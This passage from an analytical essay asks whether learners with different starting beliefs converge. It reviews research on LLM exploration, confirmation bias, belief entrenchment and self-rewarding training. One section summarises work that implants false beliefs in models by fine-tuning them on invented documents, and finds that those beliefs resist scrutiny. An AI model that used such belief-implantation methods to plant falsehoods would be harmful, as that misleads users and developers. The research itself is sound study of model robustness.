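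One could object that nobody would choose such a prior, and Leike and Hutter call the reference computers behind it unnatural. The practical worry is a milder version of the problem. If A had come to believe from its documents that the harbour archive is full of forgeries meant to mislead researchers, it would have a reason to stay away, and it could test that reason only by visiting.

The result also has limits. A dogmatic prior can't trap an agent that cares only about its next reward, because such an agent ignores the threat of later ruin. In a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead approaches the best possible behaviour. For other cases, Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, a modified agent that adds deliberate bouts of exploration. Its average shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero whatever its prior.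 But this guarantee requires it to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, since the best reward achievable from inside the trap is no higher than what it already gets.

### Active learning

The same problem appears in active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a classifier selects examples from a large unlabelled set for a person to label. Because labelling costs money, the aim is to label only the most useful examples, and a popular rule is to select those whose classification is least certain. This can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but the classifier's estimates of uncertainty are based on the labels it already has.

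Suppose a classifier has to sort 10,000 repair records from the port into raid damage and ordinary wear. In 400 of them, a clerk described raid damage in the same language as routine maintenance. The classifier starts with 20 labelled records picked at random, and there is a 44% chance (0.96²⁰) that none of them is from this group. In that case, it confidently classifies all 400 as ordinary wear. It requests labels for borderline records instead, so its error rate stays at 4% or more until those run out. The problem can't be detected from its labelled records, since they include none of the 400. Another classifier with two or three of the group in its first 20 records could avoid the mistake.

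The simplest fix is to explore at random. If one label request in ten goes to a random record, each request has a 0.4% chance of reaching the hidden group, and it takes 250 requests on average to find the first member. Any group that makes up a fixed share of the pile will turn up eventually. But most of the random labels only confirm what the classifier already predicted, and a group a hundred times rarer would take a hundred times longer to find.

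Importance weighting corrects the statistics of a selective sample. The classifier requests each label with some probability p, which is high for doubtful records and low for the rest, and counts each label it gets 1/p times. On average the two factors cancel, so the weighted error is an unbiased estimate of the error on the whole pile. If p never falls below some minimum, then with enough records the classifier with the lowest weighted error will be close to the best one available. But the estimate is noisy when p is small. With a minimum of 1%, the classifier would request labels for about four of the 400 hidden records in one pass through the pile, and each would count 100 times. The estimate of the hidden error could easily come out at 2% or 6% instead of 4%.

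A third approach sorts the unlabeled records into clusters of similar ones, then labels a random handful from each cluster. If those labels agree, the rest of the cluster gets the same label. If they are mixed, the learner splits the cluster and samples again. Because the sampling is random, ordinary statistics apply. If a tenth of a cluster were exceptions, 30 random labels would all agree only about 4% of the time. How much labeling this avoids depends on how well the clusters match the labels. The clerk's 400 records look like routine maintenance, so they may be scattered thinly through a big cluster of maintenance records. Two language models could also group the same documents differently, because each learned what counts as similar from its initial data.

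### Do language model agents explore enough?

Language models mostly don't explore well, although some do much better than others. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) summarises earlier work, which found that robust exploration was rare in 2024. By 2025, models that reason before answering explored more like people in simple, unchanging problems but still struggled in complex ones. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), models that answered without reasoning tried only about a quarter of the ten available options. They kept choosing the best of the few they had tried, and hardly tried anything new after about ten steps.

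The most useful experiment for thinking about the twins sets a model's pretraining against what it observes. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave three models a choice between three options that always paid 75, 50 and 25. Only the names of the options changed. When the names were random strings, Qwen3-32B's loss was 15 or 16% of the maximum possible, about the same as a standard UCB method's. When the worst option was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", its loss rose to between 71 and 90%, depending on the setting. OLMo 3.1 did worse still, and in a clothing recommendation task with the same misleading names, it chose the worst option on every turn.

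This is the mistake A made with the harbour archive, and here the payouts had no noise, so trying each option once would have shown which was best. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly avoided it, with losses of 17 to 27% under the same names. But when the names were kinds of clothing that general knowledge made look suitable or unsuitable, its loss rose to 56%. Austin and colleagues suspect that stronger models may rely more on such associations as tasks get harder. Exploration increased only slightly when the prompt warned that names might be misleading, but it increased a lot when the prompt also included an instruction to explore. Qwen3 and OLMo also explored far more when all the payouts were negative, perhaps because their initial reward estimates were positive and a negative payout fell below them. Each condition had only ten runs, so the percentages are rough.

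More time doesn't reliably fix the problem. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) presents search tasks with traps, which are mediocre solutions that are easy to find early. In one task, the model explores a tree whose most promising branches soon stop improving, while the best rewards lie at the end of branches that start badly. With 36 queries, GPT-5 found a reward worth 0.58 of the maximum, against 0.94 for a simple method that takes a few lines of code. With 60 queries, the scores were 0.77 and 0.97. Reasoning didn't necessarily help either. It lowered GPT-5 mini's score at 36 queries from 0.67 to 0.53.

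JafariRaviz and colleagues found two changes that did help. One was to split the same budget of queries among several independent runs and keep the best result. The other was to replace the full history with periodic summaries. They had proved that splitting can't improve on an ideal single run, so the models' single runs must have been far from ideal. Splitting keeps one bad early choice from using up the whole budget, and it might also make a self-directed learner less dependent on where it started.

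Training can also improve exploration. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that fine-tuning on expert play and reinforcement learning each made models better at choosing between uncertain options. The improvement carried over to problems six times longer than those in training, though the study also reports that a bias towards exploitation emerged. Models may therefore be able to learn how to explore from their initial data.

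### Do their searches favour what they already believe?

A learner can test a hypothesis on cases where it should hold or cases where it should fail. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. Somebody who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" without finding out that the real rule was any three increasing numbers. A triple like 1, 2, 3 breaks the guess but fits the rule, so a "yes" to it would refute the guess.

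In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on eleven models, with a variety of rules and up to 45 turns. Most models strongly preferred triples that fitted their current guess. Qwen3-32B with reasoning proposed about seven of these for every one that didn't fit, and found the rule in 41% of games. When the prompt told it to construct triples opposite in some respect to the last one, the ratio fell to about two to one and its success rate rose to 61%. Across the six reasoning models, two such prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. A triple that fits the guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower, so this preference isn't always a mistake, but most of the rules in this study were broad. Reasoning made the models more successful, but no more likely to try triples that didn't fit their guess.

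Documents are closer to the twins' case. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models small collections of invented documents, a keyword search tool and a question. In some trials the user added a wrong guess at the answer and asked the model to check it. The guess cut accuracy by 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Much of this loss arose before either model had read anything that could correct the guess. The share of trials in which a search turned up any document that contradicted the guess fell by 41 points for Sol and 55.5 for Luna. Xiao and Yu detected no loss of accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

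This looks like a search that favours an existing belief, but there are other explanations. The models may have treated the user as a reliable source or been sycophantic. Luna also tended to repeat the suggested name in its queries, and a keyword search for a name returns documents that contain it. Hypotheses the models generated themselves had smaller and less consistent effects, but those were guesses about invented people, with no training behind them. A's belief in silt would be based on many training documents. None of these experiments trained two copies on rival accounts and then let each choose what to read.

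Xiao and Yu also varied which documents the models saw first. When a document supporting the wrong answer appeared above one supporting the right answer, rather than below it, nine of the ten models adopted the wrong answer significantly more often, by 8 to 66 points. When the models got all the evidence in full at the start, the order had no detectable effect on nine of them. The two set-ups differ in more than who chooses the reading, but we would expect this contrast if early impressions matter mainly by changing what a learner reads next. A record of past failures could also hold a model back. After ten steps down a dead end, Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in only 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after an equally long neutral history. For most of the other models, the drop was under 20 points.

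A narrow search can cause many failures even when a model judges well. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), agents had to find the item that somebody was referring to in a conversation. The stronger models picked the right item 87 to 91% of the time once they had found it, and 70 to 92% of their failures came from never finding it. But finding the evidence isn't always enough. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs of research agents and found that the agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded traces and seldom used several independent tests to check one claim.

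Telling a model to look for contrary evidence has had mixed results. When Xiao and Yu instructed models to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis, the share of trials in which Qwen3-Next opened documents with such evidence rose by 22.5 percentage points, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. For MiniMax M2.5, the share rose by 7 points, but accuracy fell by 10.5.

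## Re-examining beliefs by reasoning and reading

A learner can also re-examine what it already believes. Suppose copy A gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that silt had closed the harbour by 1340, and 0.8 to a shipping register's claim that deep-hulled ships unloaded there in 1360. A closed harbour couldn't have taken those ships, so at most one of the claims is true, and their probabilities should add up to at most 1, not 1.7. A might never notice the conflict if nothing made it consider the two claims together, but some reasoning would expose it without any new document.

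Reasoning can also work out consequences. If the harbour silted up slowly, harbour taxes should have fallen slowly too, and A may have stored tax figures that it never connected with the silt. Real learners can improve their beliefs by thought alone because, unlike an ideal Bayesian, they haven't already worked out every consequence of what they know.

But thought can't supply a missing fact. Information theory has an exact version of this, the data-processing inequality. Let X be what happened to the port, M everything the learner has stored, and Y any conclusion it computes from M, with or without the help of random numbers. Then

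I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; M)

where I(X; Y) measures how much Y reveals about X. If nothing in A's memory bears on whether silt or raiders ended the port, no amount of thinking will settle it.

A contradiction also doesn't show which belief is wrong. Learner A can become coherent again by keeping the probability of the silt claim at 0.9 and lowering the register claim to 0.1, or by keeping the register claim at 0.8 and lowering the silt claim to 0.2. Its choice will depend on how much it trusts each claim, and that trust came from its initial data.

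### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have studied this kind of repair as reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for adjusting general principles and particular judgments to fit each other. A person starts with judgments about cases, looks for principles that fit most of them, revises the judgments that don't fit, and continues until nothing needs to change. The method is mostly for questions that observation can't settle, such as ethical ones.

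Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned the idea into a formal model in 2021. A learner has a set of commitments C and a theory T, and it started with commitments C₀. The model scores its position as a weighted sum:

Z = α_A · account(C, T) + α_S · systematicity(T) + α_F · faithfulness(C, C₀)

Account is high when the theory's consequences match the commitments. Systematicity is high when a few principles have many consequences, and faithfulness is high when the learner has kept its initial commitments. The learner alternates between choosing the theory that best balances account and systematicity, with the commitments fixed, and choosing the commitments that best balance account and faithfulness, with the theory fixed. It stops when neither step changes anything. The initial commitments therefore influence the process in two ways. They determine where it begins, and the faithfulness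 term keeps rewarding the learner for holding on to them.

A simplified example shows how re-examining beliefs can make learners' views more or less alike. Three copies of a learner must decide which of six chronicles to trust. Each can adopt one of two equally simple principles, either trusting eyewitnesses or trusting chronicles that another source confirms. Each gives more weight to fitting its principle than to keeping its first judgments.

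| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyewitness principle | trust | trust | trust | doubt | doubt | doubt |
| Confirmation principle | trust | doubt | doubt | trust | trust | doubt |
| A at the start | trust | trust | trust | doubt | trust | doubt |
| B at the start | trust | doubt | doubt | doubt | trust | doubt |
| Third copy at the start | trust | trust | doubt | doubt | doubt | doubt |

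A's judgments fit the eyewitness principle in five cases out of six, so A adopts it and changes its judgment of chronicle 5. The third copy adopts the same principle and changes its judgment of chronicle 3. A and the third copy disagreed about two chronicles at the start and now agree about all six. B's judgments are closer to the confirmation principle, so B adopts that one and changes its judgment of chronicle 4. A and B also disagreed about two chronicles at the start, but now they disagree about four. Every copy has become more coherent, and further reflection of this kind won't change any of their judgments.

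Andreas Freivogel later used computer simulations of the 2021 model to test whether different starting points converge. The starting points did not generally lead to a single result, but the process did increase agreement. However, the model takes the logical relations among its sentences as given, and A and B might disagree about those relations.

### Can a model reason its way out of a false belief?

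In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave language models false beliefs and then pressed the models to re-examine them. They used 24 false facts, in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example | What the original training data holds against it |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing direct |
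| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each fact, the researchers wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. They then tried three ways of getting a model to believe it. The first was a prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second was direct editing, which computes a change to the weights that links a subject to a new object, such as cakes to 450 °F. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents (about 20 million tokens), such as papers, news articles and textbook pages, mixed with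 40,000 ordinary web documents. One could produce copies A and B the same way.

Slocum and colleagues tested how closely the result resembled ordinary knowledge, a property they call belief depth. A deep belief affects answers to questions that don't mention it, survives scrutiny, and has an internal representation like that of a true statement. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompted models and document-trained models both used their false facts in such tasks, but directly edited models mostly didn't.

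Under scrutiny, models given a false belief only through a prompt dropped it, while models trained on documents usually kept it. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. One of the false facts was that Kansas voters had passed a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights, when they had rejected it. After the warning, the prompted model gave the true result, while the document-trained model repeated the invented 52 to 48% margin. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the false fact for four turns and pointed out contradictions. The document-trained models often argued back with details from their invented documents. When the researchers confronted them with real-world facts that conflicted with the belief, they tended to reply that the matter required a "nuanced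 understanding", which let them accept the facts and keep the belief.

The egregious facts were the exception. A model trained to believe in inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Critique also substantially reduced the other egregious beliefs, in some cases more when the prompt attributed the passage to a different model. Egregious beliefs again fared poorly when a model had to choose between the full true account and the full false one, shown together.

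This is roughly what we would expect, given the limits of reasoning. A model learns a great deal in pretraining that it can check inverse cube gravity against, but very little that conflicts with a made-up detail of a golfer's career. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question also predicted well how thoroughly a false fact could be implanted, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. The claim about silt in an ancient harbour is about as plausible as the one about the golfer, so A would probably defend it.

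Tests of a model's internal activity support the same conclusion. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, then trained simple classifiers to tell true from false using the model's internal activity. The classifiers caught most of the false facts, but they missed every one about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

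Longer thinking made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and lengthened its reasoning in four ways:

- They asked for up to 30 steps of thought.
- They asked for increasingly rigorous analysis from first principles.
- They told it to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day.
- They forced it to use an exact number of tokens.

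None of these consistently weakened the false beliefs. On the cake question, the model mentioned that 350 °F is commonly advised but still settled on 450 °F. It reversed its first position in at most 10% of its reasoning traces in any domain. On the egregious facts, most reversals went from false to true, but on the more plausible ones, most went from true to false.

Slocum and colleagues stopped the reasoning at about 1,200 tokens, because beyond that Qwen only repeated itself. Newer models can reason usefully for much longer. Training might also teach them to question their own beliefs, which Slocum and colleagues suspect current methods don't reward. Greater size alone doesn't seem to help, since in several model families larger models held the implanted beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones.

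Slocum and colleagues added a notice to each training document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. When asked, the model could easily tell from the notice that a document was false. Training on the documents still implanted everything except the egregious facts about as well as it did without the notice. Replacing fictional experts and institutions with famous ones made no difference either. So a model may be able to judge a source's reliability when it reasons about the source, but fail to apply that judgment when it learns from it. However, training on chats that told the model to pretend the facts were true did not implant the beliefs.

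### Does reasoning entrench what a model already believes?

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this that doesn't require knowing the right answers. It uses the property on which Doob's theorem depends, that an ideal Bayesian can't predict which way its own belief will move on average. Across all the questions on which such a learner starts with a belief of 0.9, finding out the answers raises its belief by 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and lowers it by 0.9 in the tenth, so the average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The average change is also zero for any other starting belief.

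He and colleagues therefore regress the change in belief on the belief at the start:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ · b_start + error

The estimated slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. It equals the covariance of Δb and b_start divided by the variance of b_start. If the expected change is zero at every starting belief, the covariance and the slope are both zero. A positive slope means that reasoning tends to raise high beliefs relative to low ones. He et al. call this belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update toward what one already believes, regardless of the evidence.

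They tested six models on three sorts of question. Some asked for forecasts of events that happened after the models' training data ended. Others were contested claims from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and the rest asked whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. These are the scores per step of reasoning when the models thought step by step with no special instructions:

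| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Across all prompts, 51 of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained heavily to reason, was the least entrenched overall. The average scores were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for ChangeMyView, so entrenchment was worse on questions of judgment than of fact.

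Telling a model to correct itself hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 when the model was told to consider that it might be wrong and be wary of reinforcing its beliefs, 0.075 with no instruction, and 0.082 when it was told to argue only for its existing view. Debate between two copies of a model was more promising. None of the debate scores in forecasting differed significantly from zero, but in paper review, debate scored higher than solo reasoning in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

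Small slopes could matter over many steps. Suppose one copy starts at 0.7 and another at 0.3, and each step of thought increases a belief's distance from 0.5 by a tenth, a slope of 0.1. After nine steps, without reading anything, they would be at about 0.97 and 0.03. This is only an illustration, because He and colleagues measured slopes across different questions and didn't give two copies different starting beliefs about the same question.

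In forecasting, more entrenched set-ups were also less accurate. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. In their fitted trend for step-by-step forecasts, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one slightly worse. They describe the link as causal, but it is a correlation across combinations of model, prompt and method, and a poor reasoner could be both entrenched and inaccurate for some other reason. For paper review, they report the same correlation in every set-up in one passage but write in another that the study didn't demonstrate it. Across all the models together, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, so it can be useful even when it entrenches beliefs.

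A positive slope can also arise without stubbornness, when a model's quick answers are too close to 0.5. For example, a model might give 0.6 for claims that are true 80% of the time and 0.4 for claims that are true 20% of the time. If thinking moves those answers to 0.8 and 0.2, the slope is 2, far above anything in the table, yet the Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16. The model still violates the Bayesian rule, but only because its first answers were poorly calibrated. In forecasting, the correlation with poor forecasts suggests that this isn't the main explanation. ChangeMyView has no right answers, so the explanation can't be checked there.

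The bigger weakness is in how He and colleagues measured belief. They considered models' own reports of confidence too unreliable, so they had GPT-4o read each piece of reasoning and give a probability after every step. They asked GPT-4o for its own belief as an independent observer, starting before it had read any of the steps. The score may therefore partly reflect how GPT-4o responds to a one-sided argument. Three other models' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and the ratings of two people, who each rated about 20 problems, correlated at 0.88 and 0.72. These correlations show that different readers get similar impressions from the text, but not that the model that wrote it would have stated the same probabilities.

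### How far does reading move a model?

Reading can supply the facts that reasoning lacks, and it can change a model's answers even when nobody is trying to persuade it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models 51 political survey questions on subjects such as gun control and single-use plastics. They then gave each model up to 80,000 words by a conservative or progressive author and asked the questions again. In a second condition, the model researched the same topics on the web and chose its own sources. They also measured behaviour by giving the model a task in which its choice of action implied a position.

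The table gives the percentage of answers or actions that changed sides:

| Model | Stated belief after reading | Stated belief after research | Behaviour after reading | Behaviour after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
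| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |

Research changed stated beliefs less than reading did, perhaps because the research agent kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. Behaviour changed by about the same amount in both conditions. After research, GPT-5 changed a tenth of its actions but hardly any of its stated answers, so measuring the belief gap between A and B only from what they state could miss part of the change.

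Conversation had larger effects than reading. When Geng and colleagues had models discuss moral dilemmas and questions about safety, ten rounds of debate changed 54.7% of GPT-5's stated positions, and persuasion that relied on relevant information changed 72.7%. They chose safety questions on which the two models disagreed, and the other model was trying to win, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for reading.

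These shifts may be consistent with Slocum and colleagues' finding that false beliefs survive argument, because the political questions had no factual answer and the models' positions on them may have been weaker than a belief built up by 40,000 documents. The 13.5% of answers that changed also partly overstates the shift, since the net movement was much smaller. Before reading, 21.6% of GPT-5's answers were conservative. Conservative books raised that share by 7.2 points, and progressive ones lowered it by 1.4, perhaps because there was less room to move in that direction. If the two sets of books contributed equally to the changed answers, about a third of those answers moved against the lean of the book GPT-5 had just read. Some of those changes are probably noise, since a model can answer differently when asked the same question twice.

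### Evidence or exposure?

Under Bayes' rule, a text with no bearing on a claim should not change how strongly a learner believes the claim. If the text's tone or general outlook changes the belief anyway, that change is an effect of exposure.

Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a book's evidence from the effect of its framing by removing the evidence. For each question, they blanked out the 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences in the book that were closest to it in meaning. On a smaller set of books and questions on which Grok 4's answers were very easy to change, it still changed 83 to 90% of them after reading conservative books, however many sentences were missing. DeepSeek V3.1's shifts showed no consistent trend as more sentences were removed. They conclude that the shifts come mainly from the text's broader framing, not from specific information about the topic.

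That is plausible, but the test can't establish it. A book of 80,000 words has about 4,000 sentences, so even the largest deletion removed perhaps a twentieth of it. A general argument about liberty can also give a reader reason to change their view of gun control without mentioning guns, and a search for similar sentences might miss it. The reverse test didn't clearly support the conclusion either. Grok 4 changed 77 to 90% of its answers when it read only the relevant sentences from the conservative books, nearly as many as when it read the books with those sentences removed.

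Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, propose a more direct measure. Their benchmark has 2,400 simulated histories of a user talking to an assistant over 10 to 50 sessions. In some sessions the user gets new evidence and changes their mind. In others there is only conversational pressure, and the user's view should stay the same. After each session, the assistant estimates what the user believes. The Evidence Sensitivity Index is then

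share of evidence sessions with an update − share of pressure-only sessions with an update

where an update is a change of more than 0.15 in the estimate. A model that updated after 80% of the evidence sessions and 30% of the others would score 0.5. With access to earlier sessions, all seven models scored above zero, from 0.19 for Llama 3 8B to 0.63 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So even the weakest of these 2024 models distinguished evidence from pressure to some extent, though far from perfectly.

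The benchmark tests whether a model can follow someone else's changes of mind, so it provides only indirect evidence about how the model changes its own. There is also reason to be cautious about its results. A second measure, meant to detect drift without evidence, compares the directions of the assistant's and user's updates. When the user's view doesn't move, the formula gives a perfect score of 1 whatever the assistant does, yet Myakala and colleagues report scores between 0.57 and 0.81.

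Subtracting one rate from the other is still a good idea, and it could be applied to A's own answers. An experimenter would measure how often A changes its answer about the port after reading a relevant document, then subtract how often it does so after reading an irrelevant document of the same length. A high rate for both would mean that A was responding to exposure.

Slocum and colleagues made a different comparison, using questions with known answers. They gave a document-trained model a simulated research task in which a web search returned a detailed account of the truth. This weakened the model's false beliefs far more than telling it to scrutinise them or arguing with it. But the original model also moved towards the falsehood when the search returned the false account. For most kinds of fact, it chose the falsehood about as often as the trained model chose the truth after reading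 the true account.

Those models relied too little on what they already knew, but they weren't necessarily ignoring evidence. A detailed search report is evidence, and a reader who can't check it has some reason to believe it. If A and B behaved the same way, one authoritative account of the port could close most of the gap between them, whether that account was right or wrong. Their weights would still differ, so the gap could return once the account was no longer in context, unless they had also trained on the conclusions they drew from it.

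## Training on one's own judgments

A developer can write a model's conclusions into its weights by training the model on them, and no teacher is needed if the model also decides which conclusions are good. Suppose copy A learns this way. Each round has four steps:

1. A program gives A a question, such as why the port fell out of use.
2. A writes two answers.
3. A grades both answers.
4. Training changes A's weights to make the answer with the higher grade more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the current model.

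The updated model writes and grades the answers in the next round. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues proposed language models that reward themselves this way. The questions come from outside, but the grades, unlike those from an experiment, don't depend on what really happened to the port.

### A proof about the starting point

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified version of this loop and prove that its dependence on the initial model decays exponentially with the number of rounds. This decay applies to the initial model's uncertainty, not its preferences, so the theorem does not show that enough rounds of self-grading would erase the influence of the initial data.

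In their version, a model's grade for an answer is the log of the probability it gives that answer:

r_t(y | x) = log π_t(y | x)

where π_t(y | x) is the probability of answer y to question x after t rounds. They describe the model's condition with a single number, the policy condition number:

κ_t = average over questions x of 1 / π_t(y* | x)

where y* is the model's own likeliest answer to x. If a model gives its likeliest answer a probability of 0.5 on every question, κ is 2. If it gives 0.01, κ is 100. Long answers make κ large, because the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If no token in a 50-token answer has a probability above 0.9, the answer's probability is at most about 0.005, and κ is at least 194.

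In this theory, a model fails on a question if it gives its most likely answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. With δ at 0.1, for example, it fails if that probability is 90% or less. The definition doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a model that gives a wrong answer a probability of 1 on every question has a failure rate of zero.

Fu and colleagues first show that one round may not be enough. In the worst case, the failure rate after one round is at least on the order of √(κ₀ log|Π| / n), where n is the number of samples and |Π| is the number of models that training can choose between. They set the threshold for this result at one half. If an answer has more than half the probability, a model that picks the most likely token at each step will always produce it, but this method can miss the most likely answer when its probability is lower.

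Their main theorem covers T rounds with n samples each. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the failure rate is at most

1/(γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely answer on any question in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the second most likely one. The theorem assumes that c and γ are above zero, that training can reach the ideal result of an update, and that a step-size setting, β, is at most about 1/√n. The initial condition number κ₀ appears only in the last term, which shrinks exponentially as T grows.

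The decay matters less than it seems, because c also covers round 0. Every likeliest answer starts with a probability of at least c, so κ₀ is at most 1/c and the last term never exceeds the first. Together, all the rounds after the first can therefore at most halve the bound. The first term also depends on the initial model, since c can't exceed the lowest probability that model gives to any of its likeliest answers.

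### What the loop does to a belief

The effect on A's beliefs follows from the update itself. With unlimited samples, the next model is the distribution π that maximises

average of log π_t(y | x) over answers y from π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_t)

The second term is the penalty for change. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the current model, and a larger β allows a larger step. The solution multiplies each answer's probability by e to the power of β times its grade, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Because the grade is a log-probability, that factor is the answer's current probability raised to the power β. So each round raises the distribution to the power 1 + β, and after T rounds

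π_T(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^((1+β)^T)

When there are two possible answers, each round multiplies the log-odds between them by 1 + β. Suppose A slightly favours silt, at 0.55, and B slightly favours raiders, with silt at 0.45. With β at 1, their probabilities for silt are:

| Rounds | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
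| 4 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.997 |

Both copies lose their initial uncertainty, and their initial preferences determine where they end up. The difference in log-odds between Bayesian learners who interpret evidence the same way stays constant, but here it doubles every round, even though neither copy has seen any evidence. It is as if A treated its own opinion as testimony from an independent witness, then consulted that witness again once the opinion had grown stronger.

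Fu and colleagues don't derive this formula for repeated rounds, but their proof is consistent with it. To show that the model becomes confident after one round, they first show that it usually gives a high probability to the *initial* model's most probable answer. The trained model's own most probable answer must then be at least as probable. They also acknowledge that the early rounds reward the model's confident outputs and don't fit any external preference. But they describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed initial model amplifying its own biases, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

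The paper also uses β inconsistently. In the objective above, a larger β means a larger step, but in the training loss and the proof it means a smaller one, and the exponent becomes 1 + 1/β. Both versions give 2 when β is 1, so the table holds either way. But they differ greatly for the small β that the theorem requires, which is about 0.01 with 10,000 samples per round. At that value, the objective raises the log-odds by 1% per round, while the proof's version multiplies them by 101, which takes the probability of A from 0.55 to within two billionths of 1 in one round.

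Training on its own judgments also favors the model's most likely sentence, which may not express its most likely claim. Suppose A assigns a probability of 0.3 to one sentence that names silt as the cause, and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2 to three sentences that name raiders, for a total of 0.7. After five rounds with β at 1, the silt sentence has a probability of 0.994, because it was the most likely single answer at the start. Grouping answers by meaning before grading them would avoid this reversal, but the total probability of the raid answers would then rise to nearly 1.

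### Why self-grading can still improve a model

Sharpening improves a model's performance if its most likely answers are usually right. Suppose a model faces 100 questions with two possible answers each, and always gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. If the more likely answer is right on 80 of the questions, the model will get an average of 56 right when it samples answers according to their probabilities. After enough rounds of training, it always gives the more likely answer and gets 80 right. It could have scored 80 at the start by always choosing the more likely answer, so the training has brought out knowledge the model already had. On the other 20 questions, the probability of the right answer has fallen from 0.4 to almost zero.

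Fu and colleagues note that in experiments, self-rewarding models improved most in the early rounds and then levelled off, which they consider typical of exponential decay. Sharpening would produce the same pattern, because improvement would stop once the model always gave the answers it rates highest.

A model that writes out a judgment of each answer could do better than this, because its grades need not match its confidence. For example, A might prefer silt when it answers quickly but notice on inspection that the silt answer conflicts with a shipping register. If A then grades the raid answer 0.1 higher than the silt answer in every round, and β is 1, the log-odds of silt fall by 0.1 per round. An initial belief in silt of 0.55 would fall to 0.5 after two rounds, and a belief of 0.9 would do so after 22. With enough rounds, the grades would outweigh any initial preference. If B gave the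 same grades, the copies would come to agree.

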